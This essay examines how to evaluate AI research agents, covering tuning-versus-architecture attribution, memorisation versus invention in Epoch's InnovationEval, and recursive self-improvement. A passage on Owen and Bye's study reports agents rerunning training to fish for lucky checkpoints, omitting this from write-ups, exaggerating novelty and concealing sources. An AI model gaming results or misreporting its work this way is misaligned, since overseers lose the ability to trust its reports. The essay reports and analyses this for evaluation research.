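A later study, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), reports that the best result of a search usually came from a lucky seed. The study picks the best of 100 random settings, retrains with it seven times, and reports the mean and standard deviation.

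Automated architecture search, an ancestor of today's research agents, was also tested against a simple baseline. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) drew architectures at random and stopped the unpromising ones early. This gave a perplexity of 56.4 on the Penn Treebank, compared with the published result of 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. On small photographs, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%. DARTS, a newer method, still beat this random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

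Li and Talwalkar also looked for the materials needed to repeat the experiments in 12 recent papers on architecture search. None was exactly reproducible, because each lacked something such as the code, the random seeds or a record of the tuning. Most reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search.

Comparisons between new and old optimizers also depend on whether each gets the same number of training steps or the same running time. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon and SOAP reach a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data takes 1.45 times as long with Muon as with AdamW, and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so the advantage shrinks considerably when all three have the same running time.

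The best learning rate for Muon and SOAP was also about twice AdamW's, so an evaluator who gave all three the same rate would handicap at least one of them. The best settings can change with model size too. The tuning tables in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) list 13 settings for SOAP, including a learning rate of 0.008 for a model with 130 million weights and 0.004 for one with 300 million. A baseline tuned at one size may therefore be badly tuned at another.

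### An agent that could only tune

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, March 2026) reports the real experiment closest to the invented example. Wijaya adapted autoresearch to small models with about 8.6 million weights. One agent could change both the architecture and the settings, and another was told to change only the settings. Both used GPT-5.4 and ran about 100 five-minute experiments per search.

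Wijaya repeated this on English text, proteins, and SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of characters. The scores are in bits per byte (lower is better), averaged over three to five searches.

| Data | Original code | Tuning only | Tuning and architecture | Share credited to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 | 81% |
| SMILES | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 | −51% |

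On English text, most of the gain depended on changes to the architecture. On SMILES, the agent that could only tune did better than the agent that could also change the architecture. Architecture's share of the gain was negative there because the second agent had the same number of experiments and spent some of them on architectures that didn't help, not because new architectures made the models worse. On proteins, the differences were too small to support a conclusion.

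The 81% follows the same convention as the 50% in the invented example. Wijaya credits tuning with whatever it achieves alone and gives the architecture the rest, including any gain that requires both. To calculate a Shapley value, he would also need an agent that could change the architecture but not the settings. One of his controls keeps the default settings but picks architectures at random, so it can't stand in for such an agent.

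Luck also affects the comparison with the original code. The original code ran only once, while each agent's score is the best of about 100 experiments, so part of the 0.006 that tuning seems to gain on English text could come from picking the best of many noisy scores. The comparison between the two agents is fairer because both ran about the same number of experiments.

### What 94% of the variance means

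Li (2026) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, also from March. Over 27 days, agents using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 10,469 experiments to design models that detect collisions in dashcam videos. Li reports that architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6%, and concludes that the agents were searching for architectures and not just tuning.

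The method is analysis of variance. Li puts the experiments into groups with the same architecture and calculates

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where y is the score of one experiment, ȳ the average of all scores, ȳ_g the average of group g, and n_g the number of experiments in it. If the groups have very different averages but the scores within each group are close together, η² is near 1.

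This is not the share of an improvement that architecture caused. Suppose an engineer starts with architecture A at a score of 0.90 and tunes it to 0.92. The engineer also tries architecture B twice and gets 0.50 and 0.52. The overall average is 0.71, and

η² = 4 × 0.20² / (4 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.01²) = 0.998

Tuning produced the entire improvement from 0.90 to 0.92, even though architecture explains 99.8% of the variance. Trying a bad architecture raised that percentage without improving the result.

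Something similar happened in Li's data. The main architectural choice is the backbone, a pretrained network that turns the video frames into features. One of the six backbones never scored above 0.556 in average precision, while the best reached 0.9245. With the best backbone, the choice of encoder, the next component, explains only 3.5% of the variance.

The 94% also comes from just 838 of the 10,469 experiments, in 12 groups, because bugs had spoiled most of the earlier ones. The groups differed greatly in size, and when Li took ten experiments from each group that was large enough, architecture explained 50%.

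On a second dataset, meant to confirm the finding, architecture explains 75%, but Li drew the 31 configurations at random, without an agent. The result shows that backbones and encoders matter for detecting collisions, but it can't show what agents do, because a random search of the same options also gives a high percentage.

The options were mostly a fixed menu of six backbones, five encoders and four ways of combining the frames, which together give 120 architectures. An agent choosing from this menu does the same kind of work as a program that chooses a batch size from a list. Li and Talwalkar treat architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimisation for this reason. The choice may matter a great deal and require knowledge of the field, but someone else has already invented and programmed every option on the menu.

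The agents went beyond the menu at least once, by joining the features of three backbones. They produced more than 50 versions of this idea, and the best scored 0.9010, which put it tenth. They also seem to have chosen well from the menu, since their best result after 50 experiments was 0.020 higher than the best of 50 random configurations.

The best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 over three days in late February, in jumps that followed four bug fixes. Before the fixes, the program ignored the loss setting and always averaged the frames, whatever the agent requested. A judge who read the agents' configurations would have labelled many experiments as tests of a new loss when the loss had never changed.

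### A gain of 26.9 points, step by step

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) divided an agent's gain among the individual changes it made. Their August study followed one agent for about ten weeks as it improved an image classifier. Ordinary attention compares parts of an image, but this classifier's attention compares channels, which are the separate features that a network computes across the whole image.

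The agent tested one change at a time and kept each change only if accuracy rose. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%.

| Change | Gain in percentage points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layers after attention | 21.41 | 79.5% |
| Learning rate, warm-up and image augmentation | 2.58 | 9.6% |
| Shortcut connections | 0.81 | 3.0% |
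| Extra loss terms on intermediate layers | 0.74 | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 1.38 | 5.1% |

The first experiment produced four fifths of the gain. The agent turned on feedforward layers, which are part of every standard transformer but were switched off in the starting code. It did this by changing a setting, so the log records the experiment as a configuration change. The change would count as tuning under Si and colleagues' rule, but a judge who counts architecture as part of the learning method would call it algorithmic. Either way, the layers clearly helped, and adding them took little imagination.

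The total gain also depends on how weak the starting point was. If the original code had included feedforward layers, only 5.51 points of gain would remain, and the learning rate, warm-up and augmentation would account for 47% of them. The new layers also add weights, and the model grew from 1.7 million weights to about 6 million during the project. Without a control of equal size, it is hard to say how much of the 21.41 points came from the type of layer rather than the larger network.

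A later experiment shows how much the order matters. Adding the feedforward layers at the start gained 21.41 points, but when the agent removed them 38 experiments later, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points. The log calls the later version "deep pure CA" (channel attention), so it may have had extra attention layers to compensate. Even so, the improvements made in between probably provided much of the same gain. The 79.5% therefore measures the layers' contribution when added first, and a Shapley value could be much lower.

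Many of the smaller steps may be noise. The agent accepted six changes that raised accuracy by 0.05 percentage points or less. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the smallest of these gains, 0.01 points, is one more correctly classified image. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted step with new seeds, and they studied only one search.

Some of the larger tuning gains were real but specific to the dataset. Mixup is a technique that blends pairs of training images. Switching off Mixup and a related technique raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points. In the next phase, which used a larger model and a dataset with 100 classes, switching Mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points.

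### A redesigned scheduler and a smaller population

Lv and colleagues' November study of agents that write solvers includes one case where the agents clearly changed the method and another where a single parameter explains the result. The agents were Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-code with Kimi K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lv and colleagues froze each finished solver and ran it ten times on each new problem, which guards against selecting a lucky run.

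The scheduling problem is to find the order in which jobs pass through a row of machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The original solver repeatedly removes some jobs from the schedule and puts them back in better places. On new problems, its schedules were on average 2.05% longer than the best known, while those from the agents' improved versions were 0.45% to 1.08% longer.

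The agents had reorganised the search. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, let the solver vary how many jobs it removed and sometimes accept a slightly worse schedule, and made it search more intensively near the end. Three agents also wrote solvers without seeing the original. On average, these solvers beat the supplied best known results by 0.22% to 0.46%, which the original solver never did in 1,800 runs.

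The other problem, the travelling salesman problem, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The agents started with a mature solver that keeps a population of 300 candidate routes and combines them to produce better ones. Lv and colleagues also ran this solver with the population reduced to 100 and no other change. The table shows how much longer the routes were than the best known ones.

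| Solver | Problems used in development | New, larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original, population 300 | 0.3708% | 2.2405% |
| Original, population 100 | 0.0217% | 0.0143% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0060% | 0.0144% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0048% | 0.0203% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0084% | 0.0511% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0035% | 0.0734% |

Every agent greatly improved on the original solver. Kimi K3 removed more than 99% of the excess length on the new problems, but so did reducing the solver's population size, which only requires changing one number. A smaller population probably lets the solver finish improving its routes within the hour allowed for each problem.

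The agents' solvers beat the smaller population on the problems used in development, which had up to about 19,000 cities. None beat it on the new problems, which had 21,000 to 48,000 cities. GPT-6 Astra's solver ranked first in development but last on the new problems, mostly because of poor results on the two largest. Its extra changes seem to have suited problems of the size used in development.

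The scheduling result has no comparable control. Lv and colleagues did not retune the original scheduler, so we don't know how far simple parameter changes would have reduced its 2.05%. They also did not remove the agents' changes one at a time. The solvers that agents wrote without the original are good evidence that agents can design an effective scheduling method. The code for the improved versions shows a real redesign, but measuring how much of the gain depended on that redesign would require a retuned baseline.

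## Whether an apparently new method was remembered

Experiments can show that a new loss term caused a gain, but not whether the agent worked the term out or recalled it from a paper in its training data.

### Three meanings of "new"

A method is new to the starting code if the code did not contain it, which anyone can check by reading the code. It is new to the model if the model did not learn it in training and the agent did not look it up during the task. It is new to the world if nobody has published it.

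The smear gate that Karpathy's agent took from modded-nanogpt was new only to nanochat's code. If an agent independently works out a technique that someone published last month, the technique is new to the model but not to the world. Training data can also contain ideas that were never published as research, such as a trick in an obscure code repository, and an agent that repeated such an idea would seem to have invented it.

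A company that wants cheaper training only needs a method its code lacks, and a researcher who claims a discovery needs one that is new to the world. For judging whether an agent can invent, it matters most whether the method was new to the model. An agent that works out a published method, rather than recalling it, has shown an ability it could use on unsolved problems.

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, rejects the view that a model's output is never really new because the model can only recombine its training text. It applies the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention, meaning that a learner tries things without knowing which will work and keeps the ones that do. According to the paper, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers is a process of this kind. If so, a model can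 finish training with knowledge that no document contained. It is then harder to test whether a method is new to the model, because a search of the training text would miss whatever the model had learned by trial and error.

### What a knowledge cutoff guarantees

Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or no text. If a method first appeared anywhere after all training had ended, the model cannot have learned it from its training data. Evaluators often compare the cutoff with the date of a paper instead, which is weaker evidence because the method may have appeared before the paper and the training data may include some text from after the cutoff.

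An idea often appears in public before the paper that presents it. Researchers give talks, release code and discuss unfinished work online, and another group may have published something similar earlier. Companies also keep training a model after collecting the main body of text, sometimes on newer material. The release date is therefore a safer limit than the cutoff, because fixed weights can't contain anything written after the company released them. However, an agent that can search the web may still find later work.

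A model's apparent discovery can also depend on knowledge supplied by people. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the solution. One example is Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, where a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The prompt contains no mathematics, but specialists may have contributed some during training. An expert who writes training exercises could teach a model an unpublished trick, which a literature search would not find.

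A model may not remember a paper published before its training cutoff, because the training data may omit the paper or include it only once among trillions of words. A publication date before the cutoff therefore doesn't show that the model remembered the method, though a date after the cutoff can sometimes rule that out.

### The method the agents had to find

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used dates to construct a test called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports its first results. Agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a paper that the models had never seen.

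The technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced in January. It addresses a weakness of GRPO. In its simple form, GRPO gives each answer i in a group the value

A_i = r_i − (the group's average reward)

and applies that value to every token in the answer. Suppose the model writes four programs and one passes its tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the working program gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If one of the failed programs has a single wrong character, training still makes all its tokens less likely. If all four programs fail, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

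SDPO makes the model its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the training program collects feedback, which can be an error message or a correct answer from another attempt. It then runs the failed attempt through the model again with the feedback included, and calculates how probable each token has become. The model writes nothing new at this stage. A token's value is

A_t = log [ p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

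Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code whose output includes n, and the feedback is that it should leave n out. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model gave the "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The log of the ratio is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, so training makes that token less likely. A token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. The model therefore learns which part of its answer was wrong, even if every answer in the group failed.

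On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. When both methods were tuned and compared across five subjects and two models, SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten cases after five hours of training.

SDPO was a reasonable target because it uses familiar parts. Researchers had already used a strong model to grade the tokens that a weaker one wrote. Hübotter and colleagues replaced the strong model with the model that wrote the tokens, given feedback. They note that replacing the formula for the values turns GRPO into SDPO, so the two methods would be close together in a design space.

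### 3,000 GPU-hours without the internet

Owen and Bye asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to develop a novel post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. (Post-training is the further training of a language model that can already predict text.) Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for 125 days, and no internet access. The agents had to do all the work themselves, from the first idea to the decision to stop.

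The table also includes three later tests, in which the models had some access to SDPO.

| Agent | Access to SDPO | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| Fable 5, separate experiment | The paper's text | Fell short of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, abandoned it and fell short |
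| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Rebuilt part of SDPO; the highest score, but still short |

The 35% figure does not account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Owen and Bye got 15% by comparing scores after similar running times and counting only the part of the method that the task allowed. If SDPO's gain were the 7.6 percentage points from the programming experiment, 15% of it would be about 1.1 points. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, so it is not evidence of invention.

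When they stopped making progress, both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and waited for a lucky one. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye do not decide whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

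The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Both described in detail mechanisms that did little. They barely mentioned earlier work, although the agents' reasoning showed that they had based their methods on existing ones. A judge who read only the write-ups would probably have overestimated both the gains and the novelty.

An agent's reasoning is therefore better evidence of where an idea came from than its final account. But the reasoning is useful mainly when it names a source, because a model can use a remembered idea without mentioning its source or being able to identify it.

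### When the models already knew the answer

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the task. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account of the method mentioned neither SDPO nor any other earlier work, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that memory mostly explains Astra's score. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

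Giving the agents the idea did not close the gap, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. Carrying out an idea involves more than writing code that runs. Hübotter and colleagues report that two refinements made SDPO's training much more stable. One keeps the teacher from changing too quickly, and the other uses a different measure of how far the teacher's and student's predictions differ. An agent that tried only the basic formula might get several bad runs and decide that the idea was wrong, which may be roughly what happened to Fable 5.1.

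The difficulty of carrying out the idea also makes the main result harder to interpret. An agent succeeds only if it has the idea and gets it to work:

P(success) = P(idea) · P(works | idea)

Suppose an agent has an idea as good as SDPO in half its attempts, but can make such an idea work only one time in five. Its chance of success in each attempt is 10%, so two such agents making one attempt each would both fail 81% of the time. The failures of Sol and Fable 5 are therefore good evidence that they could not complete the whole task, but only weak evidence about whether they could think of a method like SDPO. To investigate whether they could, evaluators would have to search the records for promising ideas that the agents implemented badly or dropped.

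In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), an October benchmark, the model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Sherburn keeps the eight tasks secret so that they do not enter training data. The best human expert attempts used 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A leading model can therefore choose experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem. But a good score does not require a new method, so the result does not show whether the model can invent one.

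The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) seem at first to contradict Epoch's conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the results. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents ran on Opus 4.8, and a second test used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

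Epoch's agents had trouble carrying out an idea, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. The findings are compatible if the hard part is the work after the code runs, such as deciding whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or one setting is wrong. Owen and Bye would count that work as execution, while Kirgis and colleagues would count it as research.

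InnovationEval has used only one target paper, and SDPO may be unusually easy or hard to find. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, but the November issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), lists no second run among its main items. Newer models have probably read about SDPO, so each generation needs a new target paper with a large gain that others can reproduce, and each target may be usable for only a few months.

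### Ideas that match recent papers

There is also some evidence that models can arrive at recent ideas. In January 2026 Si and colleagues reported that several of their models' ideas closely resembled papers released in the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. Claude-4.5-Sonnet suggested rewarding answers that differ from the others in their group, to encourage the model to explore different solutions. Claude-4.5-Opus suggested mixing information from the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, which resembles a published component called a canon layer.

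Si and colleagues see this as a sign that automated researchers could support frontier research, but they did not assess the ideas' novelty. They count the three months back from the time of writing, not from the models' cutoffs, so the training data could have included early versions of the papers or discussions of them. The canon layer also resembles the smear gate from the nanoGPT speedrun, from which Si and colleagues adapted their starting code. Opus may have remembered the smear gate or another similar method without having seen the canon layer paper.

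Independent rediscovery is plausible too. People who read the same papers often think of the same next step, and a model has read far more papers than any person. Some matches should also occur by chance. If one in a thousand of the three models' 3,900 ideas happened to resemble a recent paper, there would be about four matches. Si and colleagues do not report how often matches occurred. A one-sentence idea can also resemble a paper without containing the part that was hard to work out.

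Arbitrary details can help distinguish remembering a method from rediscovering it. Two people may reach the same central idea because there are good reasons for it, but those reasons don't determine the arbitrary choices. If a published method involves five choices, each between two equally good options, someone who rediscovered the idea would match all five only once in 2⁵ = 32 times. An agent that matched all five and also used the paper's unusual variable names would very probably be remembering the method. If it reproduced only the central idea, it could have either remembered or rediscovered it.

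### Testing for memory

Evaluators can choose a paper that is unpublished or that appeared after the model's release. The model then cannot recite the text, but it may still remember earlier work on the same idea. Grading against the paper can also be too strict, because an agent may find a good method that differs from the paper's. Authors who grade agents' work on their own question, as in the shadow evaluations, may recognise a good alternative but may also favour their own approach.

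A LessWrong post, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, describes an experiment with four recent AI safety papers. Seven models saw each paper's main claim and had up to 64 tries to propose the experiments that the researchers had hidden. Together, the models proposed experiments that matched all eight hidden claims for one paper, but only two of seven for another. The researchers and a critic in the comments agreed that the models had probably not memorised the papers. A match with published work therefore doesn't by itself show that a model remembered it, especially if the next step was fairly obvious.

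The same post shows how memory tests can fail. The researchers first asked each model whether it recognised the papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for *Alignment Pretraining*, but the critic pointed out that Haiku had come out in October 2025 and the paper in December. The researchers then asked the models to guess the authors from the titles alone. For *Conditional Misalignment*, three models named four of the five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, and none of the models named the fifth. For two other papers, the only correct guesses were "Li" and "Wang", both very common surnames.

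The critic suggested giving a model only a paper's title and authors, asking it for as many details of the contents as possible, and comparing its answers with those of a model that cannot have seen the paper. Fable 5, for instance, correctly reported that in one of the critic's own papers a specially trained model wrote type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) under evaluation but not in ordinary use, a detail nobody would guess from the title. The critic's test is better, although a stronger model may also guess better than the older one used for comparison. Evaluators could correct for this by measuring how many details the stronger model guesses correctly about papers that appeared after its release. A low score still wouldn't rule out memory, since a model can retain an idea from a paper without retaining anything else about it.

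Experts can search the literature for earlier versions of a method. Finding one shows that the method is not new to the world, and the earlier version's date helps to show whether the model could have been trained on it. If the search finds nothing, the method may still exist under another name, in another field or in a company's private code. A search can't establish that a method is new to the model, because an earlier version from before the training cutoff may or may not have influenced the model.

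Unlike outside experts, a model's developer can search the training data. The search would have to look for the idea and not only for particular words, and it would still miss anything the model had worked out during reinforcement learning. The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model, identical except that one never sees a chosen paper or anything that discusses it, and give both the same research task. If only the copy that had seen the paper found the paper's method, memory would be the likely explanation. But training a leading model twice is extremely expensive, and a model small enough to train twice may be too weak to find the method.

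An approach that needs fewer resources would be to count how often a model's ideas match papers from each month before and after its cutoff. Matches should fall sharply around the cutoff if the model mainly reproduces ideas from its training data, but decline gradually as the field moves on if it mainly builds on them. The drop might be less distinct because training data often has limited coverage of the last few months before a cutoff.

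Tests of invention need more hidden methods. If researchers lent evaluators ten unpublished methods and an agent found none, its true success rate on methods of that kind would probably be below about 26%, since an agent with a higher rate would fail all ten less than 5% of the time. With a single method, even an agent that succeeds on half of such tasks has a 50% chance of failing. The evaluators could also run every task twice, once with only the problem and once with a short description of the method added. Comparing the results would show how often the agent failed because it lacked the idea and how often because it could not make the idea work.

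## What the share says about AI improving AI

An agent that reliably invents methods could still have little effect on the speed of AI development, while one that only tunes existing methods could have a large effect. People still base forecasts on the share of an agent's changes that are algorithmic. They expect that if most changes alter how models learn, and these changes build on one another, each generation of agents will produce a better successor faster than the last one did. If most changes only tune human-invented methods, they expect the gains to run out once the settings are close to their best values.

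Neither forecast follows from the share alone. The changes have to cause real gains, and those gains have to hold in much larger models. The next generation of agents has to find further gains of similar size. There also has to be enough compute and human attention to test and approve changes as fast as the agents produce them.

### Repetition and bottlenecks

Suppose the first generation of agents makes training 10% more efficient, and each later generation finds r times as much as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, where successive improvements add up, the total is

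g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

where g is the first improvement. With r = 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. With r = 0.9, it can approach ten times the first. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

The algorithmic share does not appear in this formula. It may affect r, because tuning a setting stops helping once the setting reaches its best value, while there may always be a better method to find. But new methods can also get harder to find as the easy ideas run out, and each one brings new settings to tune.

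Work that agents don't do limits the speed too. If agents take over a fraction p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic estimates Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development. If that work took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, research would be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

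Compute for testing is a separate limit. If a convincing trial of a new method uses 1% as much compute as the final training run, and a laboratory devotes 10% of the final run's compute to trials, it can test ten methods, even if its agents propose thousands. More ideas help only if the agents are also good at choosing which ones to test.

Agents seem to be getting better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to make that choice at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices help whether the next step is a new loss function or another learning rate, so a laboratory could speed up a great deal without any rise in the algorithmic share.

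### Methods that matter only at scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

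An invention's compute-equivalent gain is 5× if it matches the old method's result with a fifth of the compute. Experiments on small models changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the normalisation or the way of encoding token positions. Most components were worth less than 2×. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave 7.9×, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7×. Likewise, if an agent finds ten changes that each give a 10% gain, the combined gain may be much less than 2.6× (1.1¹⁰).

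Adding other studies' estimates for changes that were not tested directly, such as better data, raised the total to about 76×. Small models therefore gained far less from a decade of research than the figure of 22,000 suggests.

Much of the missing progress seems to appear only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar sizes, and found that the transformer's lead grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute of large 2023 runs gives the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

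| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

A count of changes would give the transformer no more weight than a new optimizer, and it might not count the second row as algorithmic at all. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put more of any extra compute into model size and less into text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Following the newer advice means changing model size and training length, which is tuning, so one of the two changes that mattered most at scale would lower the algorithmic share.

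These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trend from 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations upwards and extended it to 1.3 × 10²², more than a million times that number. The top two rows still account for most of the gain if the gap between the two trends is 25% larger or smaller. But the researchers concede that few people have tuned LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

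Ho and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about scale. They fitted equations to published results from hundreds of models and found that changes in how performance grows with scale contributed little to progress. Newer models in such historical data tend to be larger, which makes the effect of better methods hard to separate from the effect of size. Controlled training runs are better at separating the two, but the runs here cover only small models.

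*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of what this could mean for automated research. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. The usual assumption is C = A·T, so algorithms ten times as good give ten times the capability. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

With A and T both at 100, C is 10,000. If agents suddenly raise A to 1,000, C stays at 10,000 because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. When T later doubles to 200, C rises to 40,000, whereas it would have risen only to 20,000 with the old algorithms. The agents' work therefore raises C only once new data centres supply more compute.

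The same work offers another explanation for the history. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, people or agents might look for and find other kinds of methods. The past would then be a poor guide to how much a lack of compute would limit automated research.

### What a few hours on one GPU can show

Agents' experiments use far less compute than large training runs. A GPU that performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a fairly generous figure, does 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in one of autoresearch's five-minute runs and 4.3 × 10¹⁹ in AI4AI-Bench's twelve hours. The 2023 scale in the table is about 43,000 times the autoresearch figure and 300 times the AI4AI-Bench figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Three more years at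 that rate would make both gaps about 70 times larger.

Many gains should still carry over to larger models. The refinements people made to the transformer after 2017 seemed to help by about the same factor at every model size Gundlach and colleagues tested. The changes Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one, although both are tiny by commercial standards.

The most valuable methods may be ones that fail a small test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method needs 5% more compute than the old one in a small run, but its relative efficiency rises by a factor of 1.78 with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10,000 times the compute, it is about 9.5 times as efficient as the old method. An agent that keeps only changes that improve the score would have discarded the new method after five minutes. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and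 they infer that a shortage of compute can prevent researchers from discovering methods as well as from using them.

Testing at several sizes would help, because the invented method would go from slightly worse than the old one to three times as efficient over a hundredfold range of compute, and a change that large is easy to detect. The evaluator would have to tune both methods at each size, because the best settings can change as models grow.

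Scaling up can also look like algorithmic progress when nothing new has been invented. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which makes training roughly twice as efficient as with an ordinary transformer. Suppose a laboratory trains a larger version of the same mixture-of-experts model every year. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. A claim that algorithmic progress is accelerating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

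### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The 26% comes from the first measure and is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated to what extent Claude had led it. Claude could be rated as leading whether it devised an optimizer or managed a long search for the best batch size.

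The share of code that Claude writes is much higher. The Next Web's headline gives 80% and The Decoder's gives over 90%. Anthropic's August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), states that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. These figures classify code only by who wrote it, so a logging tool counts as much as a new learning rule of the same length.

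In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the process while humans remain involved.

Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This definition is broad enough to include help with debugging that doesn't make the whole process much faster. Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile completely unless AI's contribution grew a great deal in those weeks or replaced progress that would have come from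 elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses a longer list. It covers how much staff use agents, how that usage compares with labour costs, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, lines of code changed, and an index of model capability.

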